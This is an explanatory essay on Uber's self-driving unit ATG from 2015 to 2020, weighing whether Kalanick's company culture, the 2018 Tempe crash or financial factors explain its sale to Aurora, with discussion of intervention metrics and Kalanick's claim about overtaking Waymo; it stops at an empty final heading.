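# Uber's self-driving car programme and the role of company culture in its failure

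## Uber's self-driving programme from 2015 to 2020

Uber, the American ride-hailing company, built its own self-driving cars from 2015 until December 2020, when it agreed to hand the whole unit, the Advanced Technologies Group (ATG), to Aurora, a self-driving start-up. ATG, which had its headquarters in Pittsburgh, never ran a robotaxi service, meaning one that carries paying passengers with no human driver. In March 2018 one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona.

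People disagree about why the programme failed. Some blame the company culture under Travis Kalanick, Uber's co-founder and its chief executive until 2017. Company culture means the shared habits and unwritten rules that determine what people in a firm are rewarded or punished for, and what they are afraid to say. Kalanick blames his successors, who he says closed a programme that was catching up with Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's self-driving project. Dara Khosrowshahi, the chief executive who sold Uber's self-driving unit, ATG, has cited money, partners and Uber's weakness in hardware as well as the fatal 2018 crash. The dispute also concerns safety culture, the part of company culture that governs how people notice, report and act on risk. A firm can be aggressive in business and still have a good safety culture, so evidence about one is not enough to judge the other.

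### The hiring in Pittsburgh

By 2015 Uber was six years old, and investors valued it at $50 billion, according to Pittsburgh's Tribune-Review. Its app matched customers with nearby drivers, who worked as independent contractors. The company had no significant robotics team. On 2 February 2015, Uber (2015) announced a partnership with Carnegie Mellon University, a leader in robotics research, and a new technology centre near the university's Pittsburgh campus. This was the start of Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG). The partners planned joint research on mapping, vehicle safety and autonomy, and Uber would fund professorships and graduate fellowships.

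Uber instead hired four faculty members and 36 researchers and technicians from the university's National Robotics Engineering Center, which had employed a little over 100 people, according to Fortune's *One Year After Announcing Pact, the Uber-Carnegie Mellon Partnership Is Stalled* (2016). More than a year after announcing the partnership, Uber and the university had not worked together on any project. The university projected that the centre's research income, which had averaged $27 million a year, would fall to $14 million. Uber gave the university $5.5 million, which some faculty saw as an attempt to make amends.

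Carnegie Mellon's leaders mostly did not see Uber's hiring of a whole team from the university as an early sign of how the company behaved. Andrew Moore, the dean of computer science, said a year later that he was very happy with how it had ended. Uber could collaborate in the ordinary way when it chose to. Its August 2015 agreement with the University of Arizona produced joint research, and Uber hired nobody away from that university. But hiring a whole team let Uber move quickly. Raffi Krikorian, who ran the Pittsburgh centre, told the Tribune-Review that there had been "nothing on Day 1". Nineteen months after Uber announced its partnership with Carnegie Mellon, members of the public were riding in the cars.

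### Why Kalanick thought Uber had no choice

On 18 August 2016 Uber announced a $300 million deal with the carmaker Volvo and the purchase of Otto, a start-up working on self-driving trucks. The same day, Kalanick explained to Business Insider's Biz Carson why Uber was in a hurry, in *Travis Kalanick on Uber's bet on self-driving cars*.

He argued that self-driving cars were coming whatever Uber did, because they would save lives and time and several companies were already working hard on them. The first company to develop them could open a ride service far cheaper or far better than Uber's. Uber's customers would then leave, he said, and "Uber is no longer a thing." Uber therefore had to be at least "tied for first", and he called the technology existential for the company. He gave no date, saying only that it was a matter of years, not a decade. When asked whether Uber was already tied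 for first, he said it was not, and that it was catching up with people who had worked on the problem for longer.

The argument holds only if the leader starts its own ride service. A leader that preferred to sell its software, or to put its cars on Uber's app, would be a supplier, and Uber could survive that. The argument also assumes that a technical lead would quickly produce cars that can go almost anywhere, which Kalanick himself did not expect. He told Carson that a network of a million cars in the San Francisco area would still need 50,000 to 100,000 human drivers for the places and conditions that the self-driving cars could not handle. A company that already had those drivers would have something to bargain with, even if its own technology were second best.

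Others were less absolute than Kalanick. Jeff Holden, Uber's head of product, expected the winner to have a unique edge but thought Uber might not need to be first, Fortune (2016) reported. Lyft, Uber's main American rival, held that the market had room for more than one company. Fortune attributed Uber's aggression to Kalanick's belief that he was playing a zero-sum game. This makes it harder to judge the role of culture, because ATG had a strategic reason to hurry as well as any cultural ones.

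By April 2019 Uber was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its filing forecast a long period of "hybrid autonomy" in which human drivers and automated cars would work side by side. Axios' *Uber committed to self-driving cars, despite setbacks* (2019) contrasted this cautious language with Kalanick's use of the word "existential". Kalanick had described much the same mixture in 2016, so the forecast had changed less than the contrast suggests. Uber had instead softened the claim that second place meant extinction.

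### From first rides to a thousand staff

The first public rides began in Pittsburgh on 14 September 2016, in four Ford Fusions with two Uber employees in the front of each. *Uber Debuts Self-Driving Cars in Pittsburgh* (Toh, 2016) carried an account by Reuters reporters who had ridden in one for about an hour the day before. The car stopped at red lights, crossed a bridge, went round a mail truck and slowed for a driver who was opening a door, with nobody touching the controls. The staff still stepped in every few miles. Moore, whose university had trained much of the team, thought large numbers of truly autonomous cars were at least another decade away.

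ATG then grew quickly. At the time of the crash in March 2018, it had over 1,000 staff at offices in Pittsburgh, Tempe, San Francisco, Toronto and Detroit, according to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). That report is by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and issues recommendations but does not assign legal blame. ATG had test sites in all of these cities except Detroit, and also in Scottsdale, which like Tempe is in Arizona. Tempe had 40 test cars, 254 people to sit in them and 16 supervisors.

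The Toronto office opened in 2017 as a research group, and Uber promised more than $150 million for its work there. Raquel Urtasun, ATG's chief scientist, led the office, as Firstpost's *Uber's self-driving car unit is in the spotlight ahead of IPO* (2019) noted. The truck project that came with Otto completed a 120-mile automated delivery in October 2016, but Uber closed it in July 2018 to put all of ATG's effort into cars, according to Fleishman's *Uber Puts the Brakes on Self-Driving Truck Program That Spurred Lawsuit* (2018).

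Uber spent $230 million on self-driving research in 2016, $384 million in 2017 and $457 million in 2018, according to VentureBeat's reading of the 2019 filing. The 2018 figure slightly overstates the cost of the cars because it also covers other technology programmes, including the flying-taxi project Elevate (Uber, 2019). By then ATG had built more than 250 vehicles and carried passengers on tens of thousands of trips.

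Kalanick left in June 2017 after a run of scandals, but Uber remained optimistic about self-driving cars. At Davos in January 2018, Khosrowshahi predicted that real autonomous cars would be on the road within 18 months (Domonoske, *Uber Sells Its Autonomous Vehicle Research Division*). ATG had stopped carrying passengers two months earlier to concentrate on development. After the crash, it took its automated cars off public roads for nine months, then limited them to a one-mile loop near the Pittsburgh headquarters at no more than 25 miles per hour. Investors remained interested, and a group led by Toyota put $1 billion into ATG in April 2019.

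### How the cars worked

An automated driving system consists of the sensors, software and computers that drive a car without human input on the routes its engineers designed it for. The NTSB described in detail the system ATG was using on a modified Volvo XC90 in March 2018.

The self-driving system would switch on only along routes that ATG had mapped. To make each high-definition map, an employee drove the route by hand while the car's sensors recorded lane markings, kerbs, traffic signals, signs, slopes and buildings. In the Tempe area, ATG also set a limit of 45 miles per hour and ruled out highways, heavy rain and snow.

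On the road, the car relied mainly on three kinds of sensor. Lidar measures distance by timing the reflection of laser light, and the single unit on the Volvo's roof covered the full circle around the car to more than 100 metres. Eight radars measured distance in the same way with radio waves, reaching up to 180 metres in a narrow beam and 65 metres in a wide one. Eleven cameras helped to identify objects and read signs and traffic lights. The computers continually matched these readings against the map to work out where the car was. They used satellite positioning only to locate the car when the system took over.

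The software then went through the same steps again and again:

- **Detection.** The system registered that something was there and calculated its speed and heading.
- **Classification.** It labelled the object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", which meant unknown.
- **Path prediction.** It estimated where the object would go next, from the usual goal of that kind of object and from the positions already recorded. It would generally expect a vehicle in a traffic lane, for instance, to carry on along the lane.
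- **Motion planning.** It compared that prediction with the car's own intended path, and slowed or steered if the two crossed.

Each step depends on the one before, so an early mistake affects the later steps. If the software misclassifies an object, it assigns that object the wrong goal, predicts the wrong path and may calculate that the car does not need to slow down.

The last safeguard was an employee whom ATG called the vehicle operator and the press often calls the safety driver. The operator had to watch the road with hands hovering over the wheel and a foot above the brake, and could take over at once by steering, braking, accelerating or pushing down a red knob. Until the autumn of 2017, a second employee sat alongside to log unusual events on a laptop. ATG then replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to one person. It is hard to stay attentive while watching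 a machine that rarely fails. Safety researchers call this problem automation complacency, and it tends to get worse as the machine becomes more reliable.

### Why miles per intervention is a rough measure

An intervention occurs when a vehicle operator takes control from the system. Miles per intervention is the number of miles driven divided by the number of interventions, so 100 miles with five interventions gives 20. Much of the argument about whether ATG was catching up relies on such figures, which are easy to misread as a score for the software.

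The most obvious problem with judging self-driving cars by how often they need human help is that roads differ. Kalanick joked to Carson that he could deliver perfect self-driving at once in a desert with no oncoming traffic and no pedestrians. Toh recounted that in 1995 a Carnegie Mellon minivan crossed the United States with its automatic controls engaged about 98 per cent of the time. That does not show it drove better than the cars that needed help every few miles in Pittsburgh two decades later, because the minivan had stayed on highways. Krikorian compared Pittsburgh, with its steep narrow streets, snow and more than 440 bridges, to the hardest grade of ski run. Familiarity with the road matters too. ATG's cars had driven about 50,000 laps of the 11.2-mile Tempe loop where the crash happened, and a good score there would be little guide to how they would perform on a street that was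 new to them.

Interventions also differ in cause and severity. On the Reuters ride in 2016, the operator took over to let pedestrians cross, to get through a construction zone and to make a left turn across traffic, as company protocol required. Those takeovers reflect Uber's caution as much as any failure of the software. Later, the tablet in ATG's cars had two buttons for classifying a takeover, "Critical" for a potentially hazardous situation and "Autonomy" for a non-hazardous one, usually odd behaviour by the system. A single average counts a near-collision the same as a clumsy lane change, and a company can improve it by relaxing the protocol without changing the software.

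The number of miles driven per intervention also depends on the operator. A nervous operator takes over early and often, which lowers the score. An operator who is looking elsewhere when the system makes a mistake records no intervention, so inattention can raise it. A team that wants its software to learn also has good reason to send cars to the junctions they handle worst, which lowers the score.

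The measure can still be useful when the same cars drive the same routes under the same rules, because a rising figure then probably means better driving. It is much weaker for comparing companies. ATG called for a better measure in its first public safety report, published in November 2018. Eno Center for Transportation's *Uber Releases VSSA Including Need for "Tractable, Credible" Safety Metrics* (2018) highlighted the report's discussion of how to measure performance.

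### Main events

- **2 February 2015:** Uber announces its Pittsburgh centre and the partnership with Carnegie Mellon.
- **18 August 2016:** Uber announces the Volvo deal and the purchase of Otto.
- **14 September 2016:** Public rides begin in Pittsburgh.
- **February 2017:** Waymo sues Uber over trade secrets.
- **May 2017:** Uber announces the Toronto research office.
- **June 2017:** Kalanick resigns as chief executive; the board picks Khosrowshahi in August.
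- **Autumn 2017:** ATG moves to one vehicle operator per car and, in November, stops carrying passengers.
- **February 2018:** Uber and Waymo settle the lawsuit.
- **18 March 2018:** An ATG test car kills a pedestrian in Tempe; ATG halts road testing the next day.
- **July 2018:** Uber closes the truck project.
- **20 December 2018:** ATG resumes automated testing on public roads, in Pittsburgh only.
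- **April 2019:** Toyota leads a $1 billion investment in ATG.
- **7 December 2020:** Aurora announces that it is acquiring ATG.

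## The case that Kalanick's company culture caused the failure

Uber's culture had a bad reputation before one of its test cars killed someone. People who blame that culture for the end of ATG argue that Uber rewarded speed and rule-breaking and punished employees who brought bad news. They say this made the company likely to test its cars dangerously and to lose the trust it needed to keep testing them. Most of the direct evidence about the culture dates from Kalanick's last years in charge, and nearly all of it concerns the ride-hailing business.

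### The values and how Uber applied them

Kalanick spent hundreds of hours with senior executives drafting 14 company values, which he unveiled at a staff retreat in Las Vegas in 2015, according to Quartz's *Uber has replaced Travis Kalanick’s values with eight new “cultural norms”*. Many, such as "customer obsession" and "make magic", would suit any start-up. Critics concentrate on a few others. "Always be hustlin'" meant that staff should do more with less by working longer and harder. "Principled confrontation" rested on the idea that institutions sometimes have to give way to the future. "Meritocracy and toe-stepping" meant that the best idea wins and nobody should put harmony above truth or be afraid to challenge the boss.

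Taken literally, toe-stepping is a good rule for people who test dangerous machines, because it means junior engineers should contradict senior ones. Khosrowshahi, who replaced the 14 values with eight "cultural norms", said that Uber had meant it to encourage ideas from staff of any rank, but that people had too often used it as "an excuse for being an asshole." The written values are therefore weak evidence compared with what people at Uber did under them.

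*Governance Gone Wild* (Larcker and Tayan, 2017), by two Stanford researchers who study corporate governance, describes how Uber usually entered a city. The company first built up a large base of drivers and passengers. If officials challenged its legality, it kept growing and argued that the existing rules did not clearly apply to it, until it had too many users for them to shut it down. Four months after its San Francisco launch, Uber received a cease-and-desist order, and Kalanick told the Wall Street Journal that he had neither ceased nor desisted. When New York proposed a cap of 200 new Uber licences a year, Uber rallied its passengers to complain and the city backed down. The approach failed in France, where a court convicted two Uber executives and the company suspended its cheapest service. But it worked often enough to teach managers that they could start first and settle with the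 authorities later.

### Greyball

Uber also deceived officials. Its Greyball software used data from the app and other sources to identify inspectors who posed as passengers in cities where Uber had no authorisation. The app then showed them no available cars, so they could not book a ride and cite the driver. The New York Times exposed the tool in March 2017. Uber at first defended it as a way to refuse rides to people who broke its terms of service, a group in which it included opponents working with officials on "secret 'stings'". Within days Joe Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, barred staff from using it against local regulators, as DW's *Uber bans secret deception tool* (2017) reported.

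Mike Isaac, the reporter who broke the story, later wrote the best-known book about Kalanick's Uber, *Super Pumped* (2020). In it he recounts the company's fight with officials in Portland, Oregon, in the winter of 2014, when Uber entered the city against their wishes.

Greyball matters to the self-driving case because officials who allow a company to test cars on public roads depend heavily on what it tells them. Inspectors who knew about Greyball had reason to doubt Uber's word on other things. But nobody has shown that ATG used such a tool, and the people who ran Greyball were in a different part of the company.

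Other conduct at Uber also supports this case. In *Uber's About-Face*, Steinhorn (2026) recalled that when she started at Uber in 2014, she was given a burner phone and a false name so that she could order Lyft rides and recruit the drivers. She also learned to look up anyone's trips by phone number in a database that for a long time had no safeguards. Larcker and Tayan wrote that after hackers stole data on 57 million people in 2016, Uber paid the hackers $100,000 to keep quiet and hid the theft for a year. They also wrote that an Uber executive in India illegally obtained the medical records of a woman whom an Uber driver had raped, and shared them with Kalanick.

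### Susan Fowler's post

On 19 February 2017 Susan Fowler, an engineer who had left Uber two months earlier, published *Reflecting on one very, very strange year at Uber* (Fowler, 2017). She wrote that on her first day with a new team her manager sent her chat messages looking for sex. She took screenshots and reported him. Human resources and senior managers told her it was his first offence and he "was a high performer", so he would get only a warning. She could move to another team, or stay and expect a bad review from him. Fowler later met women who had reported the same man before she joined.

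Her account of what happened to people who complained is the part most relevant to safety. Managers changed her performance score after her official review, so she could not transfer and lost her place on a degree course that Uber sponsored. When she reported a sexist email from a director, her manager told her she could lose her job if she did so again. She wrote that the chief technology officer agreed this threat was illegal but did nothing.

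Fowler also described managers who fought one another for promotion. One director boasted to her team that he had withheld "business-critical information" from an executive to win favour with another. Teams changed their goals several times a quarter and abandoned projects, and staff worked to impossible deadlines. In a company like that, a hazard could easily go unreported, or a warning about it could fail to reach senior managers.

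But Fowler worked in site reliability, the group that keeps Uber's software running, not on cars. She wrote that engineers were transferring to "less chaotic engineering organizations" within Uber, so conditions evidently differed between departments. She also said that other companies later adopted a process her team had created for checking new software. Her post is strong evidence about one engineering group, and a reason to ask whether ATG had the same problems.

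### The Holder report and Kalanick's resignation

The day after Fowler published her post, Uber hired Eric Holder, a former US attorney general, and Tammy Albarrán, his partner at the law firm Covington & Burling (2017), to investigate. Their team interviewed more than 200 current and former employees, ran anonymous focus groups and searched databases holding over three million documents. A second firm, Perkins Coie, reviewed 215 staff complaints going back to 2012 and recommended discipline in 58 cases. More than 20 people lost their jobs.

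What the public calls the Holder report is a list of recommendations. The detailed findings went to Uber's board, so outsiders have to infer the faults from the remedies. CNN's *Here's what's wrong with Uber* (2017) counted 47 recommendations, and quoted Elizabeth Ames of the Anita Borg Institute, which had cut ties with Uber the month before, as saying that they painted a picture of a company that was "out of control". The main ones concerned power and complaints:

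- **Kalanick's role:** the board should consider giving some of his responsibilities to other senior managers, and should appoint an independent chair.
- **A way round the bosses:** serious complaints should be able to reach the board's audit committee without passing through management or the chief executive.
- **Star performers:** nobody should get special treatment because of rank, length of service or results.
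- **Values:** Uber should rewrite all 14 and drop those that people had used to justify bad behaviour or that were redundant, including "always be hustlin'", toe-stepping and principled confrontation.
- **Basic controls:** staff at every level should submit receipts for expenses, and Uber should keep proper records of complaints.

Covington & Burling's recommendations do not mention self-driving cars or road safety and contain nothing specific about ATG, because the board had asked about harassment, discrimination and inclusion. They confirm much of Fowler's account of complaints and show that the weaknesses went beyond her department.

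The board unanimously adopted every recommendation. On 13 June 2017 Kalanick, whose mother had recently died in an accident, took a leave of absence. He told staff he needed to work on "Travis 2.0", according to BuzzFeed News' *For Some Uber Employees, Focus On Culture Shift Comes Too Late*. Employees disagreed about whether his absence would help. One told BuzzFeed News, "I'd prefer him around even if he's an asshole." About a week later investors forced him to resign as chief executive.

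ATG was already in disorder after Uber fired the division's head, Anthony Levandowski, on 30 May over the dispute with Waymo. According to *Tidal wave of Uber news eclipses regrouping over Levandowski firing* (Tobe, 2017), his replacement was Eric Meyhofer, a former Carnegie Mellon robotics professor who would report directly to Kalanick. Within weeks, Kalanick was no longer chief executive. The direct reporting line supports the culture explanation, because there was no manager between the two men to shield ATG from the rest of Uber. Meyhofer's university background is a reason for caution, because much of ATG's Pittsburgh staff had also learned their habits outside Uber.

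Benchmark Capital, one of Uber's earliest large investors, sued Kalanick for "gross mismanagement and other misconduct". Benchmark listed the harassment claims, the medical records in India and Uber's alleged theft of Waymo's technology, so a major shareholder was already treating the self-driving dispute as part of a pattern of misconduct. Kalanick said the suit was "riddled with lies and false allegations". Benchmark also wanted him off the board, which gave it a reason to include every scandal it could.

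### Who connects the culture to the cars

Isaac's book covers the whole company, including its self-driving cars, and makes the fullest case that one culture ran through everything Uber did. He took the title from "superpumped", one of the 14 values, and told Chicago Booth's *The Book Report* that it was probably "the most unself-aware version of how to deal with corporate culture".

Journalists who covered the cars drew the connection more directly. In *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash*, published six days after the crash in Tempe, Morris (2018) argued that for over a year Uber's cars had failed more often and more dramatically than competitors', while Uber cut safety precautions and sometimes misled the public. Morris thought these problems seemed to reflect troubled leadership and the departure of many engineers. Morris also cited a New York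 Times report that Uber had moved from two people per test car to one despite some employees' safety concerns. This is some of the better evidence for the culture explanation, because it concerns ATG itself and shows managers going ahead after staff had objected. However, Uber made the change in autumn 2017, after Kalanick had resigned.

The Drive's *10 Lessons From Uber’s Fatal Self-Driving Car Crash* made the case most plainly, arguing that "rushing, avoiding oversight and manipulating perceptions" were central to Uber's culture and contributed to the death. One of its main examples is that engineers disabled an emergency braking system so that Khosrowshahi, the incoming chief executive, would have a smooth ride. If that is right, either Kalanick's culture survived his departure or the new management is partly at fault.

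Robert Sumwalt, the chairman of the NTSB, gave this explanation its most authoritative support. According to IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB*, he called the failures of the car and its operator "symptoms of a deeper problem", an ineffective safety culture. "Safety starts at the top," he added, as ISHN's *NTSB report on deadly automated vehicle crash slams Uber for safety lack* reported, and he described the collision as the last link in a long chain of decisions. However, Sumwalt was describing ATG's safety culture and did not trace it back to Kalanick's values. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* blamed the operator and the state of Arizona as well as Uber's lax governance.

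Culture could also have hurt ATG without making anyone reckless. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who specialises in self-driving cars, argued in Stanford CIS's *How Uber's toxic culture forced Kalanick out* that image and vision matter especially to investors and employees, and that a prominent leader can heavily influence both. By this argument, ATG could have lost engineers and funding even if every test had been careful.

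### The three claims the argument needs

Set out step by step, the culture explanation makes three claims:

- **Culture led to reckless decisions.** Kalanick's Uber taught people to hire aggressively, to treat permits as optional and to put progress ahead of careful testing, and ATG did the same.
- **Reckless decisions led to the disasters.** They brought on the Waymo lawsuit, the Tempe crash and the loss of public trust.
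- **The disasters ended the programme.** Without them, Uber would have kept ATG.

The explanation holds only if all three claims are true. Suppose a reader gives the first claim a 70 per cent chance of being true, and each later claim the same chance if the earlier ones hold. The explanation as a whole would then have about a 34 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), so it would probably be false even though each claim seemed likely.

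The claim that Kalanick's culture led to reckless decisions fails if something else caused them. Kalanick believed that Uber would disappear if another company developed self-driving cars first, and a polite, orderly firm with the same belief might also have hurried. The claim also fails if the worst decisions came from managers who took charge after June 2017 and had no attachment to Kalanick's ways.

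The claim that Uber's culture caused the disasters fails if careful companies would have suffered them too. Any firm that tests cars on public roads risks killing someone, and a rival can sue over a hire made in good faith. To support the claim, critics need to show that a particular decision changed the outcome, not just that Uber was careless in general.

Accounts of Uber's culture most often skip the claim about the end of the programme. Uber settled with Waymo, resumed road testing after the crash, found new investors for ATG and kept the unit until December 2020. Anyone who blames the culture has to explain why events that did not end the programme in 2018 ended it nearly three years later. One possible answer is that ATG lost time and public support because of the crash and never recovered them, so it was still far from earning money when Uber lost patience. This is a weaker claim than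 that the crash ended the programme, and it is compatible with the financial reasons Khosrowshahi gave.

In a more modest version of the argument, culture was one of several causes and made each disaster more likely. This version is easier to defend, but it does not justify putting most of the blame on Kalanick.

### Normalization of deviance and safety culture

The nearest scholarly idea is the "normalization of deviance", which the American sociologist Diane Vaughan developed in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after hot gas escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber seals were supposed to close. After earlier flights, engineers had found damage to the seals that the original design did not allow for. Each time they studied the damage, judged the risk acceptable and carried on. Each safe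 return seemed to confirm their judgement, so damage that would have alarmed them at the start came to seem normal.

This could easily happen in a test programme. A car makes an odd manoeuvre, the operator corrects it, nobody is hurt and the team records the event as routine. The team removes a safeguard, and after some months the lack of accidents starts to look like proof that the safeguard was unnecessary. ATG's cars had driven the Tempe loop about 50,000 times before one killed someone there.

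But Vaughan's theory does not fully fit the usual story about Uber. She rejected the view that NASA's managers had knowingly broken rules to keep to a schedule, and argued that they mostly followed the rules in good faith and drifted into disaster together. Normalization of deviance may help to explain ATG's daily testing, but it does not explain Uber's deliberate use of Greyball to deceive particular officials and evade regulators. NASA also had no aggressive founder, so if the theory explains the crash, Kalanick's personality matters less.

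The difference between company culture and safety culture matters here because a courteous company could still have a poor safety culture. The psychologist James Reason, who studied how organisations have accidents, argued that a good safety culture depends on people being willing to report their own errors and near misses, which they will do only if they trust their managers to treat them fairly.

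Fear of speaking up could connect Uber's company culture to ATG's safety culture. If ATG's engineers had seen what happened to colleagues like Fowler, they might have kept quiet about a hazard. Fowler's account, Greyball and the Holder report are evidence about the company culture, and Sumwalt's criticism is evidence about the safety culture. A link between the two would require evidence that fear or pressure from the wider company changed what people at ATG reported or decided. The objections to single operators are not quite that evidence, because those employees did speak up and their managers went ahead anyway.

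### The problem of hindsight

People can easily blame culture for any failure once they know the outcome. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Barry Staw asked small groups of students to forecast a company's results from its accounts, then told each group, at random, that it had done well or badly. Members told that their group had done well rated it as more cohesive, more open to change and better at communicating than members told that theirs had done badly.

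Observers of Uber could make the mistake of judging its culture by its results. Investors once admired Kalanick's aggression. Larcker and Tayan quoted an early investor who thought Uber's international expansion was probably the fastest he had seen from a venture-backed company, and by 2016 investors valued Uber at $68 billion. If ATG had beaten Waymo, business writers might well have credited Uber's "always be hustlin'" culture. An explanation that would have fitted either result does little to show why ATG failed.

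Larcker and Tayan were cautious for a related reason. They noted that leadership and culture influence company performance, according to some research, but that both are hard to measure accurately. They wrote that companies that misbehave tend to do so repeatedly, but that it is not clear how far culture is responsible or how misconduct spreads through a firm. After describing Uber's scandals, they asked whether a less aggressive Uber would have been less successful, but did not answer the question.

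The hindsight objection has limits. Fowler wrote 13 months before the crash, and reporters exposed Greyball a year before it, so neither judged the culture by the outcome. Hindsight is a bigger problem for the claim that a bad culture led to a particular death and then to the sale of ATG. The best protection is to look for specific decisions that people criticised at the time, and to check whether companies with gentler reputations avoided the same outcome.

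### Kalanick's defence

In 2017 Kalanick accepted some of the criticism. After Bloomberg published a video of him arguing with an Uber driver about pay, he said, "I must fundamentally change as a leader and grow up." But Roberts reported in Fortune (*Travis Kalanick is back*, 2026) that Kalanick now defends all his decisions at Uber and blames "extreme wokeness" for his removal.

Kalanick declined to speak to Roberts, who pieced together his view from recent podcast interviews. In his view, Silicon Valley went soft during the #MeToo movement against sexual harassment and drove out the founders who had built its most important companies. Isaac had ended *Super Pumped* by suggesting that the "backslapping bro culture" was disappearing, and Kalanick's admirers think this was a loss. Bradley Tusk, an early investor in Uber, asked what Kalanick should apologise for. Kush Bavaria, who runs an AI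 data start-up, called him "the Steve Jobs for founders of my generation". Ben Horowitz praised him as a rare kind of entrepreneur, though Horowitz's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, is backing Kalanick's new company, Atoms.

The defence has some support in the record. Many of Covington's recommendations concerned diversity, such as hiding applicants' names on CVs and interviewing at least one woman and one minority candidate for key jobs. A founder who thought diversity had little to do with running a transport company could feel that politics had brought him down. But Benchmark's complaint also covered Waymo's trade secrets and a rape victim's medical records, and "wokeness" describes neither well. Greyball and the hidden data theft had nothing to do with "wokeness" either.

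Kalanick's account of why he lost his job, even if correct, does not settle whether his culture damaged ATG, because investors could have removed him for bad reasons from a company whose habits were dangerous on the road. His defence is relevant to the self-driving programme only if ATG was also succeeding and would have kept succeeding under him.

Kalanick may get another chance to show what he would have done. His company Atoms has raised $1.7 billion, including $100 million from Uber, and has bought a company led by Levandowski. Atoms is now developing robotaxi technology that Uber has discussed using, according to a summary of a Financial Times report (Wheatley, 2026, *Former Uber CEO Travis Kalanick is returning to the robotaxi race*). Atoms denies that it is entering the robotaxi market (Popa, 2026, *Uber put $100m into Kalanick's Atoms, which hired Levandowski*).

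## Kalanick's claim that Uber was about to overtake Waymo, and the driving record

In March 2025 Kalanick said that Uber's new management had "killed the autonomous car project we had going on". He added that Uber had been "really only behind Waymo but probably catching up" and would have passed it "in short order". Contrary Research, which studies technology companies for investors, quoted the remarks in a report on robotaxis. If he is right, ATG did not fail and Uber stopped too soon, so there is much less for company culture to explain.

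### The case for Kalanick

ATG began six years after Google's project, but after two years its cars were driving about as many miles a week as Google's had a few months earlier. Engadget's *Uber's self-driving car tests aren't going as well as planned* (2017) reported that ATG's 43 active cars drove themselves for 20,354 miles in the week ending 8 March 2017, three months before Kalanick resigned. That was four times the weekly total in January. Google's cars had taken a little over 12 months to drive their second million miles, which they finished by October 2016, according to IBTimes UK's *Leaked documents reveal how often self-driving Ubers need human intervention*. That works out at just under 20,000 miles a week.

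ATG also had good researchers. Schwartz (2019), in *Uber’s self-driving car research team has issues navigating with large vehicles*, reviewed 38 publications by Raquel Urtasun, the head of ATG's Toronto laboratory. In several of them, she reported making detailed three-dimensional maps better than every competitor and at lower cost. Investors also took the unit seriously. In 2019, SoftBank, Toyota and Denso paid $1 billion for about 14 per cent of it (Fortune, 2020), which implies a value of around $7 billion.

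Kalanick, whose Uber was known for its urgency, thinks Waymo is beatable because it is slow. In March 2026 he called Waymo "obviously" ahead of Tesla, according to Electrek, but thought it lacked urgency and was weak at manufacturing cars in large numbers.

Some people who had no wish to flatter Kalanick agreed that Uber should stay in the race. Benchmark had sued him in 2017, yet its partner Bill Gurley argued in September 2020 that Uber should open-source ATG's software, as Google had done with its Android phone system. Gurley thought this would raise Uber's share price by as much as 20 per cent. Asad Hussain, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, imagined Waymo building its own ride network and Amazon giving free rides to its Prime subscribers until Uber became irrelevant. Both spoke to Bloomberg, whose report BusinessLIVE published as *Uber needs to find way to get self-driving unit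 back on track* (2020). Their views support Kalanick on the stakes, but not on how close ATG was to overtaking Waymo. Gurley wanted to open up the software because he thought ATG would progress faster that way than alone.

### 2017 or 2020?

Kalanick conflates his departure in June 2017 with Uber's agreement to sell ATG in December 2020. Khosrowshahi considered shutting the project down when he took over, but became convinced that it was important to Uber's long-term prospects, according to a New York Times report quoted by Boing Boing (2018). Uber then kept ATG for three more years.

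When Kalanick says "At the time, we were really only behind Waymo", he could therefore mean 2017, when he was running the programme, or 2020, when his successors sold it. If he means 2017, the claim depends on how ATG's cars drove in his last months and how fast they were improving. If he means 2020, it depends on what the cars could do after three more years of work.

### The leaked figures of March 2017

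Johana Bhuiyan, a reporter at the technology site Recode, obtained Uber's internal test reports in March 2017. In the week ending 8 March, the cars drove an average of 0.8 miles before the vehicle operator took over. The average had been 0.9 miles in January and 1 mile in February, before dropping to 0.71. Bhuiyan wrote that the cars were driving more and more miles but that the figures on ride quality were "still showing little progress". Pixel Envy's *Alphabet’s Autonomous Cars Had to Be Adjusted in Every Mile They Drove* quoted her at length, though its headline mistakenly names Alphabet instead of Uber.

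Uber separately counted "critical" interventions, which were takeovers that prevented harm or more than $5,000 of property damage, according to IBTimes UK. The cars averaged about 200 miles between them in the same week. Over 20,354 miles, that means that about a hundred times in seven days, by Uber's own reckoning, a car would have done serious damage if nobody had been ready at the wheel. The average also varied widely over roughly five weeks, going from 125 miles to 50, then to 160, 115 and 196. Each average reflects at least a hundred or so events, too many for chance alone to explain such swings. New software or new routes are likelier causes.

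Anand, in *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber's Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help*, published a second leak, covering Arizona in the week of 5 March. On a loop around Arizona State University, the cars averaged 1.3 miles between interventions, 15 per cent better than the week before, and drove 449 miles without a critical one. On Scottsdale Road they averaged only 0.67 miles between interventions. Morris (2017), in *Uber Sharply Lags Competition in Self-Driving Progress*, had suggested in Uber's defence that many of its miles were on the difficult streets of Pittsburgh. The Scottsdale figure weakens that defence, because a straight road with several lanes should be one of the easier places to drive.

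Bryant Walker Smith, the law professor, told Anand that one week of figures proved little and that the operators seemed to be stepping in regularly out of caution. But he said Uber would need "far better performance than these numbers suggest" before it could remove the operators.

Uber's managers had expected to remove the safety drivers already. In autumn 2016 Anthony Levandowski, the programme's fourth leader in less than two years, set a goal of running cars in San Francisco with nobody behind the wheel by January 2017. Engineers worried that this was too aggressive, and Uber instead launched a trial that December with two employees in each car. One of the cars ran a red light on the first day.

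The business forecasts were just as inaccurate. In May 2016 an Uber report predicted 13,000 self-driving taxis by 2019, and by September the number had grown to 75,000, according to Vice. Eric Meyhofer, who later ran ATG, testified that such figures were "highly speculative". Under Kalanick, Uber had already been wrong by years about how soon its cars would be ready, which is a reason to be wary of "short order".

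### How far ahead Waymo was

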